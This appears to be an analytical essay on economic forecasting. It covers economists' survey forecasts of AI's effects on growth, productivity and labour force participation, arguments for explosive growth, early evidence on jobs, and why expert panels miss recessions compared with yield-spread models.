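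The question already matters for interest rates. First Trust's *Is Productivity Growth Picking Up?* reports that Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve thinks AI may be about to speed up productivity growth, which could let the economy grow faster without causing inflation. Recent data have supported the wrong side before, when the latest official figures favoured the sceptics in 1997 and the record favoured the optimists by 2004.

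### What economists expect from AI

The Philadelphia Fed's panel gives one productivity number, so we can't tell from it what its members think AI will do. Karger and colleagues asked about AI directly between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the 69 economists they surveyed put the chance of slow progress by 2030 at 38.6%, moderate progress at 47.4% and rapid progress at 14.0%. The 38 superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving slow progress a 45.0% chance and rapid progress 12.6%.

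Each cell below shows the group's median forecast overall, then its median forecast if AI progress is rapid. The 52 AI experts are the industry and policy professionals combined. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
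| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

The average economist saw a 61% chance of at least moderate progress, but the median economist forecast growth of 2.5%, close to the 2.4% average of the previous five years. That was still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, and those eight ranged from 1.9% to 2.1%. In the rapid scenario, growth would approach the 4.06% average of 1951 to 1973, and the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the overall forecast.

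Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues report that some doubted a developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. The economists' adoption forecasts suggest how long a delay they expect. In 2024, people used generative AI in about 3% of working hours. The median economist expected that share to reach 10% in 2030, or 24% if AI outperformed people at most tasks by then.

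These reasons are sensible, but the record of the 1990s suggests how wrong such a forecast could be. The median economist expected labour productivity to grow by 2.0% a year up to 2030 overall and by 3.2% in the rapid scenario. The 1.2-point gap is as large as the largest error the Philadelphia Fed's panel made before the internet boom. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on past growth, because the survey's website displayed it prominently next to each question.

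### Fewer people in work

Economists expected a bigger change in the labour force than in growth. Labour force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist forecast 61.0% for 2030, or about 59% if AI progress was rapid, which would be the lowest since the 1960s. They expected unemployment of only 5% in 2030, or 6% with rapid progress, so they apparently thought most people who lost their jobs would stop looking for work.

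To estimate how much of the forecast fall in labor force participation by 2050 is due to AI, Karger and colleagues compared the slow scenario, where participation drops to 59.2%, with the rapid one, where it drops to 55.0%. The 4.2-point difference equals about 11 million people in today's adult population, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that the two scenarios might also differ in ways other than the speed of AI progress.

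The CBO expects labor force participation of about 62% in the late 2040s. The economists' forecast was almost three points lower even in the slow scenario, so much of their disagreement with the CBO does not come from expecting rapid AI progress.

Karger and colleagues weighted the responses to correct for their younger, more European sample. The weighting may well be right, but it lowered the median forecasts for 2050 in the rapid scenario, from 58% to 55% for labor force participation and from 4.0% to 3.5% for growth.

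### What if rapid progress becomes more likely?

Simple arithmetic shows how little the overall growth forecast depends on the odds of rapid progress. For the late 2040s, the median economist expected 2.5% overall and 3.5% after rapid progress. If the chance of rapid progress is 14%, growth g in the other scenarios must satisfy:

0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × g = 2.5

This gives g of about 2.3%. If the chance rose to 50%, overall growth would be 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 2.3, or about 2.9%. Even a 100% chance would raise overall growth only to 3.5%.

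An economist could therefore change their mind completely about AI and still forecast growth within the range of recent history. Something like this may have happened. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel similar questions, and the panel's median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, compared with 10% in the earlier survey, but the two groups' growth forecasts were nearly the same. The two groups were different people, so the higher figure doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

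For 2025 to 2029, the economists' medians were 2.0% for slow progress, 2.6% for moderate and 3.3% for rapid. Weighting them by the average probabilities gives 2.47%, very close to the overall 2.5%, although averaging medians is only approximate.

A median forecast can hide a forecaster's belief that explosive growth is possible. If she sees a 14% chance of 30% annual growth and otherwise expects about 2.3%, her average forecast is 6.2%, but her median is still close to 2.3%.

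The economists' ranges show that few of them had such a view. Karger and colleagues also asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the median answers for growth in the late 2040s in the rapid scenario were 1.0% and 7.0%. That range is much wider than the overall range for 2025 to 2029, 1.0% to 4.0%, but its top is far below 30%. Its bottom is below today's growth, so economists also thought AI might surpass people at most tasks without the economy growing any faster.

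### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters agree on the economics and differ on how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029. About 84% came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth under a given AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. They conclude that economists disagree mostly about the effects of capable AI.

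The result arises partly because the economists agreed that growth up to 2030 would be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more, but moving from 6.7% to 20% changes expected growth by only about 0.1 points. If they had expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth, the same disagreement about AI would have changed their forecasts by 1.3 points.

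The finding describes a group who mostly believe that even very capable AI will change growth gradually. It doesn't explain why they disagree with people who expect explosive growth, most of whom weren't in the sample. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two economists who chose the same scenario might have pictured different levels of AI capability, in which case some of the disagreement about effects came from different assumptions about capabilities.

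### The case for a much larger change

Some forecasts are far higher. Karger and colleagues cite a 2021 report by Tom Davidson that discusses growth rising about tenfold, to 30% a year. In 2024 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years.

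Proponents of explosive growth argue that AI could remove a limit on growth. If a firm buys more machines without hiring anyone, each new machine adds less output than the one before, because the same number of people have to run more machines. If AI can also do the people's work, that limit disappears, and output grows in proportion to the stock of machines.

Suppose each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year, the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, and 5% of the capital wears out. Then growth is:

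0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 5% a year

If AI researchers then find ways to double the output of each machine, growth becomes 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.05, or 15%. A larger economy can pay for more AI research, which raises growth again. In 2023, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models with this kind of feedback and found that growth can keep accelerating if AI automates both production and research.

The main objection to expecting 30% annual growth is that AI may not speed up some work. If AI did half of all work instantly, the other half took as long as before, and people needed both kinds in fixed proportions, output per hour could only double. Spread over 25 years, a doubling would add about 2.8 percentage points a year to growth, which would be an extraordinary boom but far short of 30%.

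The dispute therefore depends on how much essential work AI will be unable to do. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most but not all cognitive and physical tasks, so an economist can accept the scenario in full and still believe that the remaining tasks will hold the economy back. Someone who expects explosive growth has to believe that these tasks will be few or easy to do without.

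At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 points a year to total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. He thought most of the tasks AI could then affect were of low value or too hard to automate reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, up to almost twenty times his figure.

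Both estimates start from what AI could do at about the time of GPT-4 and forecast how far those abilities will spread through the economy. They therefore give little guidance on what would happen if capabilities jumped.

The fifth of economists in Karger and colleagues' sample who forecast the highest growth by 2030 were more open to a break from past trends. They mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh an ageing population and political trouble. A few thought GDP might stop being a useful measure if that happened.

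### Early evidence on jobs

If AI puts people out of work, the first signs should appear among people whose tasks it can already do. The early studies summarised by Karger and colleagues point in different directions. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they put employment in this group 19% below that of its peers.

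In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in early-career employment, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI. If AI were the cause, young workers should have done worst at the firms that used it most. A general fall in demand for the same kinds of work could also explain the decline. In the United States, the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly when ChatGPT came out, so either could have caused a fall in hiring that began around then.

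Two other US studies found little sign of disruption overall. The mix of occupations has remained broadly stable. Employment in the most exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result fits these findings if firms are hiring fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff.

A shift of this kind could be large for the young people affected and still barely show in national figures. The surveyed economists, most of whom answered after the first study came out, showed little concern about such a shift. Their median forecast for unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds in 2030 was 9.5%, or 11% with rapid AI progress, and both figures are well within the historical range.

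Economists' forecasts for particular occupations also did not match other researchers' findings about AI's abilities. Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030, then compared the answers with an established measure of how much of each occupation's work language models could speed up. They found no relationship, though the small number of answers per occupation could have hidden a weak one. Economists did expect fewer clerks and more care workers, which resembles the older view of automation, in which machines take over routine work.

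### Does a share of votes count as a probability?

The figures for rapid progress in Karger and colleagues' survey are probabilities, but similar figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel were predicted vote shares. In 2025 the Institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of AI progress. The average answer for rapid progress was about 23%, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance. Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability, and the Institute reworded its report.

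Two hypothetical forecasters could both answer 25% for different reasons. The first is sure that progress will be ambiguous, and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid, half moderate and a quarter slow. The second thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects no one to. The first therefore sees no chance that most panelists will choose the rapid scenario, while the second sees a 25% chance.

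Karger and colleagues instead asked respondents for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, which avoids the problem. But they also showed respondents the earlier panel's average shares of 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists among them put the chance of moderate progress at 47.4%, almost the same as the share they had just seen.

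This could be a coincidence, since the economists moved well away from the other two figures. But anyone who expected the votes to split that way should have given moderate progress a probability far above 48%, because it would win by a wide margin.

Critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast to be the lowest option. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load dishwashers in some homes. Because there was no lower option, the 38.6% that economists gave to slow progress includes any chance they saw of AI stalling completely. The "rapid" scenario covers everything from AI that just passes the threshold to AI far beyond it. The median growth forecast of 3.3% is for that whole range, so it may be a poor guide to what economists expect at the upper end.

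### What can be judged before 2030?

In their survey, Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts of unemployment and inflation in March 2026, growth in GDP and productivity over the year to the end of 2026, and the leading AI company's revenue at the end of that year. They should be able to score all of these by the spring of 2027. Respondents also estimated the probability that the United States would adopt each of six policies by the end of 2026. The economists' median estimates ranged from below 1% for a universal basic income to 15% for a huge federal AI programme. The results will show who forecasts the next year well, but most of these outcomes depend little on AI.

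Part of the period covered by the five-year growth forecast, 2025 to 2029, has already passed. The Philadelphia Fed's panel estimated growth in 2025 at 1.9%, and in the summer of 2026 the Fed reported forecasts of 2.1% to 2.4% for each year from 2026 to 2029. If growth in 2026 is 2.4%, it will have to average about 2.7% from 2027 to 2029 to match the economists' overall forecast, and about 4.1% to reach the rapid scenario's five-year average of 3.3%. Two more years of ordinary growth would nearly rule out a boom on that scale before 2030, but not a later one.

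Productivity will take longer to judge because it varies so much from year to year. A reader of Kishor's article commented that measured growth can swing by three to five points in a single year around a recession. Suppose annual growth typically varies by 1.5 points around its trend. The number of years it takes for a change in the trend to reach two standard errors is then:

years = (2 × 1.5 ÷ size of the change)²

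Detecting a rise of 1.2 points, the gap between the economists' overall and rapid forecasts, would take about six years. Detecting a rise of half a point, like the increase in the Philadelphia Fed panel's forecast since 2023, would take 36 years. METR's first trial with programmers showed that asking workers whether AI has made them faster is no substitute.

Adoption should give an earlier signal. If generative AI assists with well over 10% of working hours by 2027 or 2028, economists will have underestimated how quickly it would spread, and the delays they use to explain slow growth will look less certain. Labour force participation is less volatile than productivity, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. It fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and the economists expected ageing alone to lower it further.

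Even the figures published in 2030 may be misleading, because they could later be revised substantially. The estimate of productivity growth in 1996 eventually rose by 1.9 points, more than the difference between what economists expect overall and what they expect if AI progress is rapid.

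## Why do experts miss turning points?

Economists seldom forecast a recession a year ahead, and people forecasting AI have missed several jumps in test scores. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* suggests three possible reasons for the economists' record without choosing between them. Forecasters may lack the information they need, they may have it but stand to lose by speaking up, or they may take in news too slowly. A fourth possibility is that some forecasters see the turning point, but the published average or median hides their forecasts. All four could be true at once, but we can test each one.

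### Too little information

Economists work from data that arrive late and are often revised. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) documented large errors in the first estimates of US output. *Wishful Bias in Predicting US Recessions* (Smirnov and Avdeeva, 2016) reports that the gap between first and later estimates of quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points from late 1968 to 1999. If revisions followed a bell curve centred on zero, a first estimate of 1% growth would leave about a one-in-three chance that output had fallen. This calculation somewhat overstates the noise, because some revisions come from changes in what statisticians count, as with software in the 1990s.

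Poor data help explain why economists take months to recognise a recession that has already begun. Poor data explain less about why forecasts made a year ahead miss recessions, because even with perfect figures for the present, economists would still have to guess what happens next.

Many models then guess that the economy will return to normal. A simple version, in which 30% of any gap from normal growth survives each quarter, is:

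forecast h quarters ahead = normal growth + 0.3^h × (current growth − normal growth)

If normal growth is 2.5% and output is currently shrinking at 2%, the model predicts growth of 1.2% next quarter and almost 2.5% a year ahead. If output is growing, every forecast lies between the current rate and the normal one, so the model can't predict a recession that hasn't started. It can't predict a boom either, which fits the finding that economists also miss booms.

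Real forecasts look much like this. Smirnov and Avdeeva sorted the Philadelphia Fed panel's median growth forecasts from 1968 to 2015 by whether the quarter being forecast turned out to be in a recession.

| When the panel made the forecast | Average forecast for recession quarters | Average forecast for other quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Four quarters before | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Three quarters before | 3.1% | 3.1% |
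| Two quarters before | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| One quarter before | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| During the quarter | −1.2% | 2.9% |
| First official estimate | −2.3% | 3.2% |

Economists' forecasts three and four quarters before recessions were the same as usual. This is the best evidence that they don't know a recession is coming. If they had seen trouble coming and softened their forecasts, those forecasts would still have been a little lower than usual.

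A forecaster who knows nothing specific about a quarter does best by giving the long-run average every time. Forecasters with little information about distant quarters should therefore change those forecasts less from one survey to the next. Smirnov and Avdeeva find this pattern in the panel's forecasts and consider it odd.

Sudden shocks also help explain why experts miss turning points. In the recessions that began in 1990, 2001 and 2007, the panel's median forecast first showed two successive quarters of falling output only after the economy had peaked and a shock had hit. The shocks were the invasion of Kuwait, the September 11 attacks and the collapse of Lehman Brothers. The panel could not have been expected to foresee the first two. Smirnov and Avdeeva add that the economy was already weak each time, so an economist who could not predict the shock might still have noticed the weakness.

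The panel did forecast the recession of 1980, when it could see a cause. After the Iranian revolution disrupted oil supplies, the median forecast in early 1979 showed a recession in the second half of that year. The economy didn't peak until January 1980, so the forecast was a few months early, but the panel had warned of the recession a year ahead.

Forecasters with very different jobs also make similar errors. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) cites a review by Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, which found the errors of the Bank of England and outside forecasters barely distinguishable. The paper's own tests found a significant difference in accuracy only for inflation a year ahead, and only under a rule that penalises overprediction more heavily than underprediction. A central bank has no clients to impress, so the similarity suggests that forecasters lack the same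 information, although shared habits of judgment would also produce similar errors.

### The cost of a false alarm

A forecaster could believe that a recession is likely and still not predict one. Suppose a false alarm costs her F in reputation and a missed recession costs her M, and she thinks the chance of a recession is p. Her expected costs are:

if she predicts a recession: (1 − p) × F

if she doesn't: p × M

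Predicting a recession is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false alarm harms a forecaster three times as much as a miss, it makes sense for her to predict a recession only when she thinks its probability is above 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. A miss may well do her little harm because almost every other forecaster will have missed the recession too, whereas she may be the only one to raise a false alarm.

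Governments face very different costs from forecasters. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, apply the same reasoning to financial crises, and give the example of a policymaker who acts whenever the probability passes 20%. That threshold makes sense if a missed crisis costs four times as much as a false alarm. If a finance minister with that threshold and a forecaster both put the risk at 40%, the minister would act but the forecaster would predict no crisis, so a forecast published only as a yes or no would give the minister no warning. Sarlin and von Schweinitz also found that thresholds set from costs alone gave better warnings on new data, on average, than thresholds tuned to past crises.

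A well-calibrated forecaster who predicts a recession only when its probability is above 75% should be right at least three times out of four. In the 63-country data, only 5 of the 13 recessions that the consensus forecast in April of the year before happened. If each had a 75% chance and the cases were independent, the probability of 5 or fewer happening would be below 1%. The consensus is an average, and the forecasters behind it may have been overconfident, but its rare early recession forecasts don't look like those of people who wait until they are nearly sure.

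A high threshold for predicting a recession also can't explain why forecasters state low probabilities. The Philadelphia Fed's panelists answer anonymously, and they can give a 40% chance of a recession without predicting one. Yet Smirnov and Avdeeva found no survey between 1968 and 2015 in which most panelists gave at least a 50% chance of a fall in output three or four quarters ahead. In late 2022, however, economists in several surveys predicted a recession that never came, so fear of a false alarm doesn't always stop them from predicting one.

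Smirnov and Avdeeva suspect that forecasters have a "wishful bias". They suggest that forecasters may not want to frighten investors and cause the recession they predict, that nobody rewards them for predicting one correctly, and that most people hope for the best. They call their evidence indirect. Part of it is that forecasters seem to prefer small positive numbers to negative ones. But if the panel puts the chance of a fall just under one half, as it did for early 2023, its median forecast should be a small positive number, so such a forecast need not show any reluctance to predict a recession.

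Smirnov and Avdeeva also regressed actual growth on forecast growth, with an extra term for recession quarters. That term was about −5 percentage points on average, so the forecasts for those quarters were far too high. But as they acknowledge, nobody knows in advance which quarters these will be, so the regression doesn't show an error that forecasters could have corrected. They also cite stronger evidence that forecasters could have done better. Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams found that the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates predicted recessions better than the panel did. Forecasters could all see those rates, so at least some of the information missing from their forecasts was available.

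### Herding and politics

Forecasters mostly move their predictions away from one another's, though we would expect them to cluster if being wrong alone were heavily penalized. *Herding behavior of business cycle forecasters* (Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz, 2016) used a large international data set and found that forecasters deliberately scatter their predictions, especially for the following year. It also found some evidence that they do this less when uncertainty is high and when they are making large revisions. *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate Their Differences?* (Clements, 2014) found that US forecasters do exaggerate their differences, except at the shortest horizon, where they tend to herd.

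Herding therefore happens at the wrong time to explain why forecasters miss recessions a year ahead, though it could delay their recognition of a recession that is under way. Scattering doesn't help much either, because a forecaster can stand out by predicting 3.2% growth when everyone else predicts 2.7%.

Political loyalty biases forecasts. Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, matched participants in the *Wall Street Journal* survey to voter registrations and political donations. Relative to Republican forecasters, Democratic forecasters predicted growth about 0.4 points higher under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. A later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025), found that Republican forecasters were also less accurate under Republican presidents.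 This is good evidence that hope can bias professional forecasts, but the effect is small compared with the average error of almost six points in forecasts made in April of the year before a recession, and a politically mixed panel would cancel some of it out.

Forecasters with little to gain from optimism also start too high and cut their forecasts as the date approaches, a pattern economists call a walk-down. *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias* found one in the growth forecasts of economists affiliated with the Federal Reserve, who have strong reasons to be accurate. *On the Origins of Forecast Walk-Downs* links the pattern to economies falling more steeply than they rise, which makes forecasting harder in bad times. These studies show that walk-downs can happen without reputational pressure, though such pressure may still affect private forecasters.

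### Slow revision

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to test whether forecasters take in news too slowly. Suppose a forecaster cuts her growth forecast for next year from 3% to 2%, and she knows from experience that after a cut like that she usually cuts again. She should make the second cut now. If she uses everything she knows, her next revision is as likely to go one way as the other, whatever the last one was. The test is a regression:

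this revision = α + β × previous revision + error

If β is zero, past revisions don't help predict the next one. If β is positive, forecasters spread their reaction to news over several revisions. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had already suggested that forecasters dislike large, rapid changes because they look inconsistent.

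The IMF working paper ran the test on its 63 countries, regressing the change in each forecast between April and October of the target year on its change between the previous October and April, with a separate constant for each country. The coefficient β was 0.35 for the consensus and 0.21 for the IMF, both clearly different from zero. On average, when private forecasters cut a forecast by one point between October and April, they cut it by about another third of a point by the following October.

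This could explain only a small part of the recession record. In recession years the consensus forecast fell by about 2.8 points between October and April, then by another 1.6 by the following October. With a β of 0.35, the first revision predicts about one point of the second. Correcting the April forecast by that amount would have been useful, but the forecast had been 4.8 points too high the previous October.

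In recession years, the slowness seems to vanish. When the IMF paper let β differ between recession years and others, β in recession years was 0.09 for the consensus (0.35 − 0.26) and 0.02 for the IMF (0.13 − 0.11), neither distinguishable from zero (p = 0.40 and 0.82). Forecasters apparently paid more attention once things were going badly. If people missed recessions because they process bad news slowly, we would expect the slowness to show up most clearly in those years.

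This weakens the psychological explanation but doesn't refute it. The estimate of 0.09 has a p-value of 0.40, which implies a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.30, so the true value could be almost as high as in ordinary years. For the IMF's own forecasts, the drop from 0.13 to 0.02 could easily have arisen by chance.

The test also uses only revisions made from October of the year before, when forecasters had already begun to worry, so it can't detect slowness in the preceding spring and summer, when a warning would have been most valuable.

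The regression also includes a separate constant for recession years, which shows forecasts falling by an extra 1.6 points between April and October. If forecasters had been equally slow in every recession, much of that slowness would appear in this constant instead of in β. But the constant alone can't measure slowness, since even ideal forecasters would have to cut their forecasts in years selected afterwards because output fell.

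*Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) points the other way. It examined 188,639 individual forecasts for 36 countries and noted that revisions to average forecasts tend to become more predictable in recessions. Including the forecasts for 2009 made in December 2008 raised its estimate of β for advanced economies at that lead time above 1, meaning that cuts made by September predicted even larger cuts by December. The collapse of Lehman Brothers in between explains much of that result, so the main estimates exclude those forecasts. But the result covers the turn of the year, when the IMF paper's test is only beginning.

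### When sensible individuals make a slow consensus

Dovern and colleagues also found that 80% to 90% of forecasters revise at least once every three months, so the problem isn't that they neglect to update. Averaging forecasts roughly doubled their apparent slowness, measured by β. It was 0.40 for averaged forecasts in the main estimate, compared with 0.20 for individual forecasters and 0.13 for individual forecasters in advanced economies.

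Suppose, for example, that the outlook for next year changes from growth of 3% to a fall of 3%. In each round of forecasts, every forecaster sees a different, unreliable sign of the change and sensibly moves only halfway towards what it suggests. Averaging the forecasts cancels out the errors in the signs but not the caution. The average forecast goes from 3% to 0%, then to −1.5% and −2.25%, so each revision is half the one before and β is 0.5. An outsider could easily conclude that the forecasters were in denial, although none of them could have predicted their own next revision.

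If that were the whole explanation, β for individuals would be zero, but 0.20 remains. Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, found that individuals in two surveys of professional forecasters and one of US households under-react to news and anchor to their past forecasts. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, argue that professionals don't report their true beliefs, and that this can look like a psychological bias. A forecaster who wants to stand out will give too little weight to the latest GDP figures, because all her rivals have seen them. The households in Fuhrer's study had no professional reputation to protect, which suggests that strategic reporting isn't the only cause.

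### What pooling hides

Suppose ten forecasters estimate the chance of a recession. Three say 60% and seven say 5%. The mean is (3 × 60 + 7 × 5) ÷ 10, or 21.5%, while the median is 5%. The table shows how the mean and median change as more forecasters move from 5% to 60%.

| Forecasters who say 60% | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 21.5% | 5% |
| 4 of 10 | 27% | 5% |
| 5 of 10 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
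| 6 of 10 | 38% | 60% |

The median forecast barely moves while fewer than half of the panel are alarmed. Once half are, it jumps. Anyone who follows only the median will think the forecasters changed their minds suddenly.

With three worried forecasters, the mean has a better expected Brier score than the median only if the true chance is above 13.25%, halfway between the two pooled figures. Below that, the median does better, because the three were exaggerating the risk. The choice between mean and median depends largely on whether the minority usually knows something the others don't.

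Smirnov and Avdeeva provide a little evidence on this for US growth. Until the end of the 1980s, the panel's mean forecast was usually below its median because a few members were much gloomier than the rest. They tested both for bias over 1968 to 2006, using the government's second estimate of growth as the outcome. The tests found bias in the median forecasts for three and four quarters ahead, but not in the mean forecasts. When they added the years to 2015, which include the Great Recession, they also found bias in the mean forecast for four quarters ahead.

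Medians can't explain the misses in the 63-country study, because Consensus Economics publishes an arithmetic mean. But a mean doesn't add up separate pieces of evidence either. Suppose the base rate of a recession is 12%, and two forecasters each raise their estimate to 25% after noticing different warning signs. If the signs are independent, someone who knew about both would estimate 45%, and someone who knew about three such signs would estimate 67%. The mean and median would both stay at 25%. In practice forecasters read the same statistics, so combining their evidence would gain less than this, but averaging still loses most of what each of them knows privately.

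### Which of these explanations fit AI?

AI test scores rarely need revising the way GDP does. The main information problem for AI forecasters is secrecy. Better public statistics would have helped forecasters recognize the 1990s productivity boom, but they would not have revealed GPT-4's score before its release.

AI capability also has no normal level to return to, but forecasters can still rely on what usually happens, and their written reasons in the surveys show that they do. Economists cited the slow spread of electricity and computers, and bottlenecks such as energy and chips. Many of the AI Digest's respondents seem to have based their forecasts on the difficulty of the Cybench hacking test rather than on past scores.

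The reasons forecasters gave suggest that they relied on the wrong comparison, rather than hiding their beliefs or failing to notice news. A base rate from electricity is a sensible starting point for predicting how fast firms will adopt AI, but it is little help in predicting next year's score on a test where scores have been rising quickly. Written reasons are weak evidence about causes, however, because only some respondents gave them and people can find reasons for a number after choosing it. Some doubts about benchmarks were also justified, as the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified showed.

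The reputation argument fits AI forecasts least well. Hypermind's forecasters and the participants in the 2022 tournament could win prizes for accuracy and had little reason to fear a false alarm, but they underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Small prizes may have limited their effort, although even the much better paid Samotsvety group underestimated progress.

It is harder to judge whether experts revise their forecasts too slowly. AI Impacts' median date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier three times in a row. Under Nordhaus's test, that pattern would suggest slow revision, but three changes are too few for a regression and the respondents differed each time. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions, which looks more like responding to each new piece of evidence. Others over-reacted, as the AI Digest's respondents did after o3's jump on FrontierMath.

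Pooling forecasts probably matters more for AI than for recessions, because most AI surveys report medians and their respondents disagree widely. On LiveCodeBench Pro, for example, the published median did not show that a quarter of superforecasters expected much faster progress. But the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was far more accurate than the typical participant's, so publishing only the boldest forecasts would have made the overall record worse.

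### When a miss is nobody's fault

Some turning points may be impossible to forecast. If the risk of a recession were the same every year, even the best possible forecaster would have a hit rate of zero without having made a mistake.

Policy could have a similar effect. Smirnov and Avdeeva mention that central banks may prevent a recession by acting in time. Suppose forecasters predict 10 of 20 coming recessions, and central banks prevent 6 of those 10. Forecasters then predicted only 4 of the 14 recessions that happen, so their hit rate falls from 50% to 29%, and their 6 other warnings count as false alarms. But consensus forecasts made in April of the year before predicted a recession in only eight of 1,153 years without one, so prevention can't have turned many good predictions into false alarms. Forecasters could still have seen some recessions coming but left them out of their forecasts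 because they expected central banks to prevent them.

The excuse covers forecasters who fail to name the year of a recession or the month of a breakthrough, but they are still responsible for the probabilities they state. Nobody outside Google could easily have predicted Minerva's jump on MATH, but forecasters knew that few teams had tried the test. They could have assigned a higher probability to a very high score without predicting one, as Samotsvety did.

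The excuse also does not apply when the change had already happened, as with the faster growth in METR's time horizons that the median expert discounted in the spring of 2026.

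## Do other methods see turning points earlier than expert panels?

The most thoroughly tested alternative to expert panels is the yield spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Lenders usually want a higher rate for a ten-year loan than for a three-month one, so the spread is normally positive. It shrinks when the central bank raises short-term rates to slow the economy, and it can turn negative, which economists call an inverted yield curve. A slowdown often comes a few quarters later.

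### From a spread to a probability

Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, took the ten-year US Treasury yield minus the three-month yield and turned it into a probability with a probit model:

probability that GDP falls in a given quarter = N(α + β × earlier spread)

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α and β are estimated from past data. If α were −0.6 and β were −0.7, a spread of 1.5 points would give a 5% chance of a fall in GDP, a spread of zero 27%, and a spread of −1 point 54%.

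Rudebusch and Williams refitted the model every quarter on the data that existed at the time, so it had no benefit of hindsight. They then compared it with the Philadelphia Fed panel's average probabilities from late 1968 to early 2007. Squaring the errors they report gives these Brier scores:

| Quarters ahead | Panel, 1968–2007 | Yield spread, 1968–2007 | Panel, 1988–2007 | Yield spread, 1988–2007 |
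|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.068 | 0.098 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.092 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.094 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.067 | 0.048 |

The expert panel forecast better for the current quarter and the next one, and the yield spread forecast better three and four quarters ahead. Only the spread's advantage at three and four quarters over the whole period is statistically significant. The spread forecasts poorly at short range partly because the Federal Reserve may cut short-term rates once the economy weakens. That widens the spread, which can then point to growth just as a recession starts.

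The panel's year-ahead forecasts are easy to beat, though. GDP fell in 19 of the 154 quarters, and always forecasting a 12% chance of a fall would have scored 0.108. Four quarters ahead, the panel did worse than that and the spread did only about 10% better, so the spread gives some early warning, but not much.

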